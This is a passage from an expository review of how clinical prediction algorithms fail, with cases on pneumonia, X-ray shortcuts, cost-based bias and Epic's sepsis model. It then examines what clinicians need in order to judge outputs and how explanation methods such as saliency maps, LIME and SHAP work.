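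The project also tried a less accurate method that learned if-then rules people could read. One rule linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of death among pneumonia patients. This pattern was real in the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

Testing could not reveal the problem, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 5% of asthma patients die when they get intensive care and 25% would die without it. A model that predicts a 5% risk for them is well calibrated, and any test on records from these hospitals will confirm it. But if a hospital sends asthma patients home because of this prediction, they lose the care that kept their risk low. Correcting the prediction to 25% would make the model safer but worsen its test score.

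The researchers reasonably inferred that the neural networks used asthma in this way, because the networks had learned from the same kind of data, but nobody observed it directly. They knew several ways to fix the problem, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed fixing. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually aggressive treatment, and a network might then have recommended sending them home. The researchers used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could find the weight responsible and change it.

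About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to 14,199 of the project's patients. The model adds up a separate curve for each input and a few terms for pairs of inputs, and doctors can inspect each one. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846), a type of tree ensemble. The asthma pattern appeared again. The model also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, and the researchers suspect that those patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. The original project had missed both of these patterns even though some of its models were readable, so a readable model helps only if someone finds the pattern and recognizes that it is odd.

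The same pattern can be acceptable in another use. In his slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana calls the unrepaired model good for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under their usual care. But the model needs repair before a doctor uses it to decide on that care.

### A network that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a neural network on pooled images from NIH and Mount Sinai. Its AUC was 0.931 on new patients from those two places but 0.815 on patients in Indiana.

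Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images. A network that could distinguish the hospitals could therefore score well without using information from the lungs. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pneumonia images in the two collections, and NIH supplied about 80% of the others. In a random pair of one pneumonia image and one non-pneumonia image, there is a 73% chance that the pneumonia image comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image orders all these pairs correctly. In another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital and tie. Each tie counts as half right, so the AUC is about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tested this trivial ranking on their test images and got an AUC of 0.861.

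The researchers then trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai test images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

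To test whether a network would exploit such clues, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new patients from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut, because the researchers had deliberately changed only the hospitals' disease rates.

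The Indiana figures are less precise than they look, because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia. The pooled network also did at least as well in Indiana as networks trained on NIH alone (0.725) or Mount Sinai alone (0.756). Pooling the data may therefore not have hurt the network's performance, but it did inflate the headline score, which a hospital buying the system would have taken as the performance to expect.

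An engineer could have suspected a problem without any outside data, because the pooled network's AUC was 0.931 on the two groups of patients together but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 on NIH patients. A radiologist reading one X-ray at a time would not have seen this difference.

The risk remains even when a model is trained and tested at a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored one set of images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

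### COVID-19 and the letters on the X-ray

In 2020 many groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Images of infected patients were scarce, so developers often took them from one source and images of uninfected patients from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then separated the two groups perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a typical system. Its positive examples were 408 images that other researchers had collected from publications and websites, and its negative examples came from a set of 112,120 NIH images.

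The network did very well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half its predictive performance on images from Spain. Simpler models did not close the gap. The researchers also checked whether the gap arose because many of the Spanish patients had tested positive without showing anything on an X-ray. It remained when they counted only patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

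The external data showed that something was wrong but didn't reveal the cause, so the team used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark left and right, the edges of the image and the position of the shoulders.

The researchers then tested these clues by editing images. When they swapped the letters between one positive and one negative X-ray, the network's odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and almost none had as large an effect. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to its top corners raised the odds about 700-fold. These results come from individual images, so they show that the clues could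 change an answer but not how often they did. They are still better evidence than the maps alone, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and watched the output.

Some shortcuts also work at new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from hospitals they had not trained on. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both the training hospital and the new one, a network can score higher at both by recognising men. Zech and colleagues describe a more dangerous shortcut, in which a network detects chest tubes instead of collapsed lungs. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show one. Such a network could pass an external test almost anywhere, then miss a collapsed lung in an emergency department patient who has not been treated yet.

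The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021, and the University of Washington's *Allen School researchers discover medical AI models rely on shortcuts* (2021) again names text markers and patient positioning as the problem. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues similarly found high accuracy on familiar image sources and poor accuracy on new ones in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021). In Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues' *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (2024), a COVID-19 model's AUC dropped from 0.76 to 0.67 even on a second set of patients from the same institution, although a drop like this can have causes other than a shortcut.

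The X-ray systems probably did little direct harm. According to CLP Magazine, several hospitals installed one of them, COVID-Net, but it is unclear whether they used it for patient care or only for research. DeGrave told the magazine that clinical use was probably rare or nonexistent, since doctors had a laboratory test for the virus.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients with complex needs for extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, these algorithms are applied to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used, with unusually good access to its inputs, its scores, the quantity it was built to predict, and the later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

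The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict a patient's medical costs in the next year. Race was not among its inputs. As a predictor of cost, it treated Black and White patients fairly. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But the health systems were using predicted cost as a measure of need. At the 97th percentile, the score at which patients were automatically put forward for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

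The gap arose because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poorer patients' difficulty in reaching care and distrust between patients and doctors. A model that predicted cost more accurately would have reproduced the gap more closely.

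A count of diagnoses can also depend on how much care a patient gets, so the researchers looked at clinical measurements. At the same score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse control of diabetes and more severe kidney disease and anaemia.

To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. The Black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This simulation used knowledge of who was ill, which no algorithm has in advance. The researchers also trained new models on the same inputs with different targets, which gives a more realistic comparison. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black in the model that predicted cost and 26.7% Black in the model that predicted active chronic conditions. The second model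 predicted cost less accurately, as its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all spending instead of 16.5%.

Predicting cost made some sense, because the programme existed partly to save money and the Society of Actuaries had used cost to judge the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind. But it is hard to tell whether a model's target, often called the label, is a good choice by examining how the model works. An accurate explanation of a patient's score would have listed past costs, diagnoses and drugs, all of which sound relevant to medical need.

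Doctors did not correct much of the bias either. They saw extra information about patients whose scores were above the 55th percentile and could recommend them for the programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9%. Doctors can see how ill their own patients are, but they can't see whether sicker patients elsewhere have lower scores.

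### Epic's sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released a model in 2018 to predict sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues checked the model's scores against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

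The model's AUC was 0.63, substantially lower than the developer had reported. At the alert threshold studied, the model raised an alarm in 18% of stays but still missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). Only about 12% of the stays with an alarm involved sepsis. Alarms are most useful for patients whom doctors have not yet treated, but the model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

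Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that Epic disputed the study. The two sides disagreed partly about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but objected that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. The model could thus predict reasonably well which patients would be billed for sepsis, but poorly which patients were developing it.

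The timing of the inputs may also have made the model look better than it was. It used antibiotics as a predictor, but doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a score that rises after the order can look accurate without telling them anything new. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the likely reasons for the gap between Epic's results and everyone else's, though nobody has measured how much it contributed. The first version of the model was a form of logistic regression simple enough to read, so if Epic had published the weights, a doctor could have questioned the one on antibiotics without any patient data.

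Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites external AUCs for the first version ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It is an ensemble of decision trees, which is harder to interpret than the original, and Epic adapts it to each hospital's patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) says the new version is designed to predict sepsis under a clinical definition called Sepsis-3. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old one's was between 0.65 and 0.84. To check whether the new model merely reflected doctors' existing suspicion of sepsis, the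 researchers also counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Its AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90.

Most alarms are still false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that began within the next 12 hours. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also varied from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so one hospital cannot safely copy another's threshold.

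The new target also has a weakness, because the researchers counted a patient as a Sepsis-3 case only if the records showed that a doctor had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. They therefore counted patients with untreated sepsis as not having it. An alarm could also prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that later made the alarm look correct. The rate of recorded sepsis did not change after the new version was introduced, which suggests that this effect was small. The AUCs also exclude patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases.

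In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one, four years after the Michigan study.

### What exposed each fault

| Algorithm | What exposed the fault | Would a test on similar data have found it? | Could a clinician have found it from one patient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia risk | Reading a rule learned from the same project's data | No, the test patients had also received intensive care | Perhaps, if a low score for an asthma patient looked odd |
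| Pneumonia X-rays | Images from a third hospital system | Only by scoring each hospital separately | No |
| COVID-19 X-rays | External images, then saliency maps and edited images | No, the same clues were in the test images | Perhaps, with a map that highlighted the letters |
| Care management | Comparing scores with illness instead of cost | No, if the test also used cost | No, the fault lay in the ranking of patients |
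| Epic's first sepsis model | External patients and a clinical definition of sepsis | Probably not, if the test used billing codes | In part, when an alarm came after treatment had started |

Each method in the second column can miss a flaw that another would catch. Testing the pneumonia risk model at another hospital might well have confirmed the asthma pattern, because doctors there probably also treated asthma patients aggressively. Reading the care-management algorithm would have shown only a sensible way to predict cost. Questioning the target would not have revealed that the COVID-19 networks relied on letters and shoulder positions, although DeGrave and colleagues recommend a more clinically relevant target, such as a score for how much evidence of the disease an X-ray shows.

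The investigations also needed different kinds of access. The Michigan team tested Epic's model using only its scores and the hospital's records. DeGrave and colleagues built their own network because they needed one they could run on edited X-rays to see how the output changed. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the bias to its cause because they knew what the algorithm had been built to predict, which a developer can disclose in one line.

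## What does a clinician need to know to judge an algorithm's recommendation?

A clinician usually has some idea of what is wrong with the patient before seeing an algorithm's output. Judging the output means combining it with that idea, so it helps to know how clinicians reason without an algorithm.

In the 1970s, researchers observed doctors and students thinking aloud while they dealt with people playing patients. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* recounts that both groups thought of one or a few possible diagnoses early on, then looked for information to confirm or refute them. The doctors used the same method as the students but started with better guesses.

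Suppose a woman becomes short of breath the day after a long flight. A doctor might think of a blood clot in the lung, pneumonia or a panic attack. A swollen calf makes the clot more likely, and a fever would point towards pneumonia. Probability theory has an exact rule for updating these likelihoods, but *Transforming clinical reasoning* (2026) says that clinicians typically use rules of thumb instead. The doctor also checks whether the diagnosis fits a plausible causal story: sitting still slowed the blood in her legs, a clot formed there, and part of it travelled to the lung. Doctors also draw on past cases, and *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care* (2026) points out that experienced GPs often recognise a disease before they consciously analyse its features.

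The doctor then needs a plan, and *Management reasoning scripts* describes separate mental templates for making one. The template for newly diagnosed high blood pressure, for example, covers the reasons for treatment, the options, and their advantages and disadvantages. For the breathless woman, a recent bleed would change the plan because blood thinners could be dangerous. An algorithm's risk estimate is likewise useful mainly when it could change the plan.

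### What clinicians say they want

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed ten clinicians from the intensive care unit and emergency department of a Toronto children's hospital. They asked the intensive care clinicians to imagine an alarm for a cardiac arrest they had not suspected. All ten clinicians wanted to know which clinically relevant features a prediction was based on. They also wanted to know what information the model lacked, such as part of the patient's history, and would tolerate lower accuracy if they understood why the model fell short. They regarded a certainty score as a kind of explanation. Intensive care staff wanted to see the change in the patient that led to the prediction. They liked seeing examples of similar patients when working out a diagnosis, but not when they had only minutes to act.

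Few of these requests concern the model's mathematics. The intensive care clinician who wanted to know the equation and its weights added that too much detail would not be helpful.

More recent interviews had similar findings. In *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), Mingels, Piehl and colleagues interviewed eight Dutch clinicians and eight people who develop or introduce medical AI. The clinicians wanted to know where the patients in the training data came from, how many there were and whom the developers had excluded. They knew what an AUC was but could not tell from it when a prediction was good enough to act on. Some preferred sensitivity and specificity at the threshold they would use.

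The participants also compared three descriptions of the same model. They liked the model card least. A model card is a structured disclosure of a model's purpose, data, testing and limits, in a format originally meant for developers. The participants preferred the first page of Model Facts, a summary for clinicians inspired by drug fact boxes, although it left out the size of the training data and the exclusions. Everyone saw the documents in the same order, which may have influenced the ranking.

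*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (2026), by members of the same team, reanalyses these interviews. Clinicians cared more about how to interpret and act on an output than about how the model worked internally. Some learned by experimenting, including one who would enter an age of 70 for an unusually fit 80-year-old to see how the prediction changed.

In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) showed 14 Australian intensive care doctors and nurses two explanations of the same alert, which came from different methods and sometimes named different factors. The differences did not trouble participants much as long as the alert was right, and six indicated that they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. They expected to need explanations less as they got used to a tool. However, every alert in the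 exercise was correct, so the study cannot show how clinicians would react to conflicting explanations of a false alarm.

Twelve of the 14 also said that they trusted a tool more when it agreed with their own thinking. This is understandable, but agreement is weak evidence that the tool is right, because a model can make the same mistake as the doctor. Relying on agreement also conflicts with some of the Dutch participants' wish for a tool that told them something they did not already know.

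Experience affects how clinicians use the information. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested a system that predicts the risk of death for kidney patients and of preterm birth for pregnant patients. Clinicians consulted during its development had rejected a single risk score because it did not show how the illness was progressing, so the team built a chart of risk over time. In the test with 16 clinicians and trainees, senior staff searched the data for reasons to challenge the model, while junior staff used it to organise their own analysis.

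All of these samples are small, and many participants were already interested in AI. Mingels and colleagues invited 26 clinicians, of whom 18 declined. Interviews also show only what clinicians want, so testing whether providing it improves their decisions requires experiments.

### Understanding the model and understanding one output

Someone can understand how a model works without knowing why it gave a particular patient a particular score. Bakumenko and colleagues use "understandability" for knowing how a system works and "interpretability" for knowing the cause of a single decision.

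In the original MELD formula, the INR has the largest weight, but creatinine contributed more points than the INR to one patient's score of 22. A doctor who knew only the weights might look for the wrong problem.

A doctor responding to an alarm mostly needs to understand that one output, but some general knowledge of the model matters too. One AI specialist in the Dutch interviews suspected that most doctors assume a model's AUC applies equally to every patient, although the model may predict much better for some groups than for others.

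### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a model estimates that the breathless woman has a 20% risk of a clot in the lung. Her doctor also has a blood test result that is four times as common in people with a clot as in people without one (a likelihood ratio of 4). What is her risk now?

If the model did not use the blood test, the doctor should update the 20%. The calculation uses odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not:

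- odds before the test: 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25
- odds after the test: 0.25 × 4 = 1
- risk after the test: 1 / (1 + 1) = 50%

The same result follows from counting people. Of 100 patients with a 20% risk, 20 have a clot and 80 do not. If the blood test is positive in 80% of those with a clot and 20% of those without, it is positive in 16 people from each group. Half of the patients with a positive test therefore have a clot.

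If the model had already used the blood test, the risk is still 20%. The test result raised the model's estimate from about 6%, so a doctor who multiplies the odds by 4 again counts the test twice. A doctor could also make the opposite mistake, assuming that the model used the test when it did not, and leave the estimate at 20% when the risk is really 50%. Either mistake leads to the wrong decision if the doctor would order a scan at any risk above 30%.

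To avoid both, the doctor needs to know the model's inputs, even if they couldn't interpret its weights. A list of inputs isn't always enough, however. The 50% figure is based on the assumption that the blood test is independent of the model's inputs, both among people with a clot and among people without one. If the model used a related test, the new result adds less information. Its likelihood ratio among patients with the same inputs might be 2 instead of 4, which would give a risk of 33%. The doctor can at least see from the list that the two tests overlap.

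Sometimes the evidence counted twice is the doctor's own opinion. Epic's first sepsis score used antibiotic orders as an input, so a doctor who ordered antibiotics and then saw the score rise could mistake the rise for independent confirmation.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model this problem mathematically in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. In their model, an AI system's benefit is the value of the new information it supplies minus the harm from combining that information badly. When the system and the doctor share little evidence, the doctor benefits even if the doctor ignores the overlap. With more overlap, a weak system makes the doctor's decisions worse, and only a sufficiently strong one improves them. When the overlap is very large, the doctor assisted by AI never outperforms both the doctor alone and the AI alone.

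These results depend on the assumption that people treat overlapping evidence as independent. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found experimentally that professional radiologists did so. The radiologists also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and on average the predictions did not improve their performance.

### One alert, many definitions

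The doctor also needs to know what the 20% is a risk of, which can be unclear because two algorithms can use the same name for different conditions. Pierce, Sterckx and Van Biesen (2021) call this a "semantic black box" in *A riddle, wrapped in a mystery, inside an enigma*. Their main example is acute kidney injury (AKI), a sudden loss of kidney function.

A group called Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes (KDIGO) has a widely accepted definition of acute kidney injury (AKI). A patient has AKI if creatinine rises by at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours or to at least 1.5 times its baseline within seven days, or if they pass less than 0.5 mL of urine per kilogram of body weight per hour for six hours.

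A programmer still has to decide what counts as the baseline. Suppose a patient's creatinine was 0.9 shortly before admission, has not been below 1.2 in hospital, and is 1.4 today. The patient has AKI if the baseline is 0.9, because creatinine has risen by more than half, but not if the baseline is 1.2, because it has hardly changed.

The urine rule is ambiguous too. For a patient who weighs 80 kilograms, the limit is 40 millilitres an hour. If this patient passes 20 millilitres in each of five hours and 60 in the sixth, the average is about 27. A program that uses the average will raise an alert, but one that requires every hour to be below the limit will not. Among 151 heart surgery patients, 72.8% had AKI when researchers used the average and 39.7% when they required every hour to be low, according to *Definition of hourly urine output influences reported incidence and staging*.

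These choices can change how many patients are counted as having AKI. *Different applications of the KDIGO criteria for AKI lead to different incidences* applied the KDIGO definition in 30 ways to the same 1,010 intensive care patients, and the share with AKI ranged from 28% to 75%. Only 44% of the patients had a baseline creatinine available, so it had to be estimated for the rest.

Many automated systems leave out urine output because laboratory results are easier to extract from hospital records. Pierce and colleagues cite a review that found 44 interpretations of acute kidney injury (AKI) in research on automated detection, and report that 95% of the studies used only creatinine. Leaving out urine output affects detection more than the choice between published definitions does. Koeze, Keus and colleagues (2016), in *Incidence of acute kidney injury in critically ill patients*, applied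 three definitions to 1,376 patients. With creatinine alone, the incidence of AKI was 15% to 21%, depending on the definition. Adding urine output raised it to between 35% and 38% and cut the median time to detection from 24 hours to 13.

A doctor who sees only the words "acute kidney injury" cannot tell which definition of the condition the alert uses. An explanation of the alert may not help, because it could accurately cite the patient's creatinine no matter which baseline the programmer chose. The doctor needs a sentence stating the definition and how the program applies it.

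### A working test

These examples suggest a practical test. An algorithm is interpretable to a clinician if they can tell the five things in this table.

| What the clinician can tell | A mistake this prevents | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| What the output refers to | Taking a small rise in creatinine for kidney failure | Documentation |
| Which data it used | Counting a blood test twice, or not at all | Documentation for the list of inputs, and a display of the values used for this patient |
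| Whether this patient resembles those it was tested on | Relying on the 20% for a pregnant woman when the tests excluded pregnancy | Documentation, which the clinician compares with the patient |
| How uncertain it is | Treating 20% as firm when anything from 5% to 50% is plausible | Documentation for past calibration, and a range shown with the output |
| What would change it | Missing that the result depends on one doubtful reading | An explanation of the case, or a second run with that reading changed |

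Documentation covers much of this, but it describes the model rather than the patient. If a model runs at nine o'clock and a blood test comes back at ten, the documentation may list that test as an input even though the model did not use it for this prediction. Software can solve this problem by showing each value with its time. It can also show a range around the estimate. Neither requires more documentation or an explanation of the model's reasoning.

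The last row is the only one that may require an explanation of the case, and a clinician who can rerun the model with different inputs may not need one. But reruns are easy to misread. Entering 70 as the age of a fit 80-year-old gives the prediction for a typical 70-year-old with the same other inputs, who may not be a good match for the patient. A change in the output also does not show what treatment would do. Adding asthma to a patient's history lowered the predicted risk in the pneumonia model, but asthma does not protect anyone from pneumonia.

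The table does not include the model's weights. A neural network that nobody can interpret could pass this test if its makers supplied the right information. QRISK2, a simple formula, failed it in SystmOne because GPs could not see which diagnoses the formula had received.

### Reasons or a track record

Passing the test does not give a clinician the model's reasons, which some writers think clinicians also need. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, argue that a medical explanation should help a doctor understand causes and justify an intervention, and that accuracy alone does not justify trust. The clinicians in Toronto similarly saw explanations partly as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues.

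Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, believe that accuracy is enough for today's patient, and that the best reason to look for causal explanations is to improve the care of future patients. But they insist on one form of transparency, a clear definition of every term the algorithm uses, because nobody can judge the accuracy of a prediction without knowing what it predicts.

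How much an algorithm's reasons matter depends partly on what the clinician uses its output for. If an alarm prompts a doctor to go and see a patient, a good track record on similar patients is probably enough, because the doctor can look for the cause at the bedside. A track record is less useful for choosing a treatment when the right choice depends on the cause. For example, doctors usually give fluid to a patient who is passing little urine, which helps if the patient is dehydrated but can be dangerous if the heart is failing. They could not distinguish these cases from an acute kidney injury alert, even one with an excellent track record. A list of the model's reasons would not help either if it named only creatinine and urine output in both cases.

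## Do explanation methods show what the model really did?

A doctor can read the reasons for a MELD score in its formula, but developers often supply a post hoc explanation for a neural network, such as a heat map or a list of influential inputs. The explanation can look sensible even though the network relied on something else. It can also be correct even when it looks absurd, as when saliency maps for the COVID-19 networks highlighted the letters on an X-ray.

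Innani and colleagues distinguish an explanation's "causal validity" from its "causability". An explanation has causal validity if changing the highlighted feature changes the model's prediction. It has causability if it helps an expert reach a clinically useful understanding. Only causal validity bears on faithfulness, and an explanation can have either quality without the other.

### Saliency maps

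The simplest saliency maps colour each pixel by its gradient, which measures how much the model's score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter and the rest stayed the same. For a model that computes 3a + 2b, the gradient is 3 for a and 2 for b for every patient. A neural network's gradient varies from image to image, so the program recalculates it for each one.

A gradient shows only the effect of tiny changes, so it can be misleading. If a network's score for pneumonia is already near the maximum, slightly brightening the shadow on the lung may hardly change the score, even though removing the shadow would reverse the answer. A method called Integrated Gradients addresses this by adding up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

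Grad-CAM, a popular method in medical imaging, works on a larger scale. Near its output, an image network holds a stack of coarse grids, each recording where a certain learned pattern appears in the image. Grad-CAM takes these steps:

1. Calculate how strongly each grid affects the score for the diagnosis in question.
2. Multiply each grid by that weight and add the grids together.
3. Set negative values to zero.
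4. Stretch the result to the size of the image.

Suppose there are only two grids, with weights of 0.8 and −0.3. A cell where the two patterns have strengths 5 and 2 gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.3 × 2 = 3.4 and appears bright. Because of the third step, the finished map omits any area that counted against the diagnosis.

### LIME

LIME and SHAP, two other common methods, need only query access. A small invented example shows how they work. A black box predicts a patient's risk from two findings, A and B:

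| Findings present | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| A only | 20% |
| B only | 10% |
| Both | 40% |

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates the black box for cases similar to one patient's. The program makes many altered copies of the case, collects the black box's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to those outputs, counting the copies most like the patient more heavily. The weights in the sum are the explanation. To alter an image, the program divides it into patches and blanks out random selections of them. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, used 1,000 altered copies for each X-ray.

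If all four cases in the table count equally, the best-fitting sum is 5%, plus 20 points for A, plus 10 points for B. It gives the patient with both findings a risk of 35% instead of 40%, and it is also wrong by five points in each of the other cases. No simple sum could fit better, because A and B reinforce each other and a simple sum leaves that out. Giving the patient's own case more weight would reduce the error there but increase it for less similar cases.

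The altered copies are also a problem because a tissue slide with black squares on it is unlike anything in the training data. Innani and colleagues warn that such artifacts distort the explanation.

### Shapley values

SHAP is based on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the model's inputs, and the payoff is the difference between the patient's predicted risk and the baseline. The share of input i is

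φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the number of inputs in the group, and v(S) is the model's output when only those inputs are available. The second bracket is what i adds to the group. The first is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. The formula therefore adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages what i contributes.

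With two findings there are two orders:

- If A comes first, the risk goes from 10% to 20% and A gets 10 points. B then takes it from 20% to 40% and gets 20.
- If B comes first, the risk stays at 10% and B gets nothing. A then takes it from 10% to 40% and gets 30.

On average, A receives 20 points and B receives 10. Together they account for the 30-point difference between the 10% baseline and the patient's 40%. B receives 10 points even though B alone changes nothing.

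This is a reasonable way to share credit, but a doctor who sees "B: +10 points" on a screen could easily misread it. Patients with B alone stay at the baseline, so B does not add 10 points to everyone's risk. Without B, this patient's predicted risk would fall by 20 points, from 40% to 20%, rather than by 10.

The most dangerous misreading is that treating B would make the patient safer. Suppose B is a fever caused by an infection. Paracetamol would lower the temperature and the predicted risk, but the infection would remain. The Shapley value describes how the model calculated the risk, and the model may have learned B only as a sign of something else. A SHAP chart for the pneumonia model would have accurately shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk. Mattioli and Pelillo suggest that such attributions may be enough to communicate a risk, but that justifying an intervention requires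 a counterfactual or mechanistic explanation.

Most models need a value for every input, so when SHAP leaves an input out, the program fills the gap with values from a background group of other patients. The choice of group can change the explanation. A creatinine of 2 raises the predicted risk compared with healthy people, but could lower it compared with patients on dialysis. Filling gaps this way can also create patients who could not exist, such as a pregnant man. The number of possible sets of inputs doubles with each added input, passing a million at 20, so for models with many inputs the program usually estimates SHAP values from a sample of these sets.

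### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have changed the model's answer. If the hospital raises an alarm at 30%, the patient with both findings triggers it, but would not have done so without B. An engineer can check that this is true of the model by running the altered case. The explanation is incomplete, however, because removing A would also have prevented the alarm, and software that displays only one counterfactual omits the other.

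Rudin (2018) adds in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that the smallest change may differ from person to person. A program might treat stopping a drug as a small change for everyone, although it would be dangerous for some patients.

### Prototypes and concepts

A prototype network classifies an image by comparing parts of it with stored examples from its training images. For example, it might match a shadow in a new mammogram to a tumour in an old one and score their similarity. It adds up these scores to reach its answer. The comparison is part of the calculation, so it shows a doctor something the network really used. But the similarity score comes from a neural network, which may rate two patches as alike because they came from the same scanner.

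Examples can also come from a separate program. *Towards Transparent Healthcare* describes one called ABELE, which has been tried on skin images. It generates artificial images, some that the classifier puts in the same class as the patient's image and some that the classifier puts in a different class. The doctor has to infer the reason for the classification by comparing the two groups.

Concept-based methods use terms that doctors already know, such as dead tissue or a certain arrangement of glands. With one of them, TCAV, an engineer tests a network that is already trained. The engineer collects images with and without the concept, finds the direction in the network's internal numbers that separates the two sets, and measures whether a step in that direction raises the score for cancer. A concept-bottleneck model is built to estimate how strongly each concept is present and then calculate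 the diagnosis from those estimates alone, so a pathologist can correct a wrong estimate and see the diagnosis change. However, an estimate labelled "dead tissue" can also carry other information, such as which laboratory stained the slide. TCAV is limited to the concepts someone thought to test.

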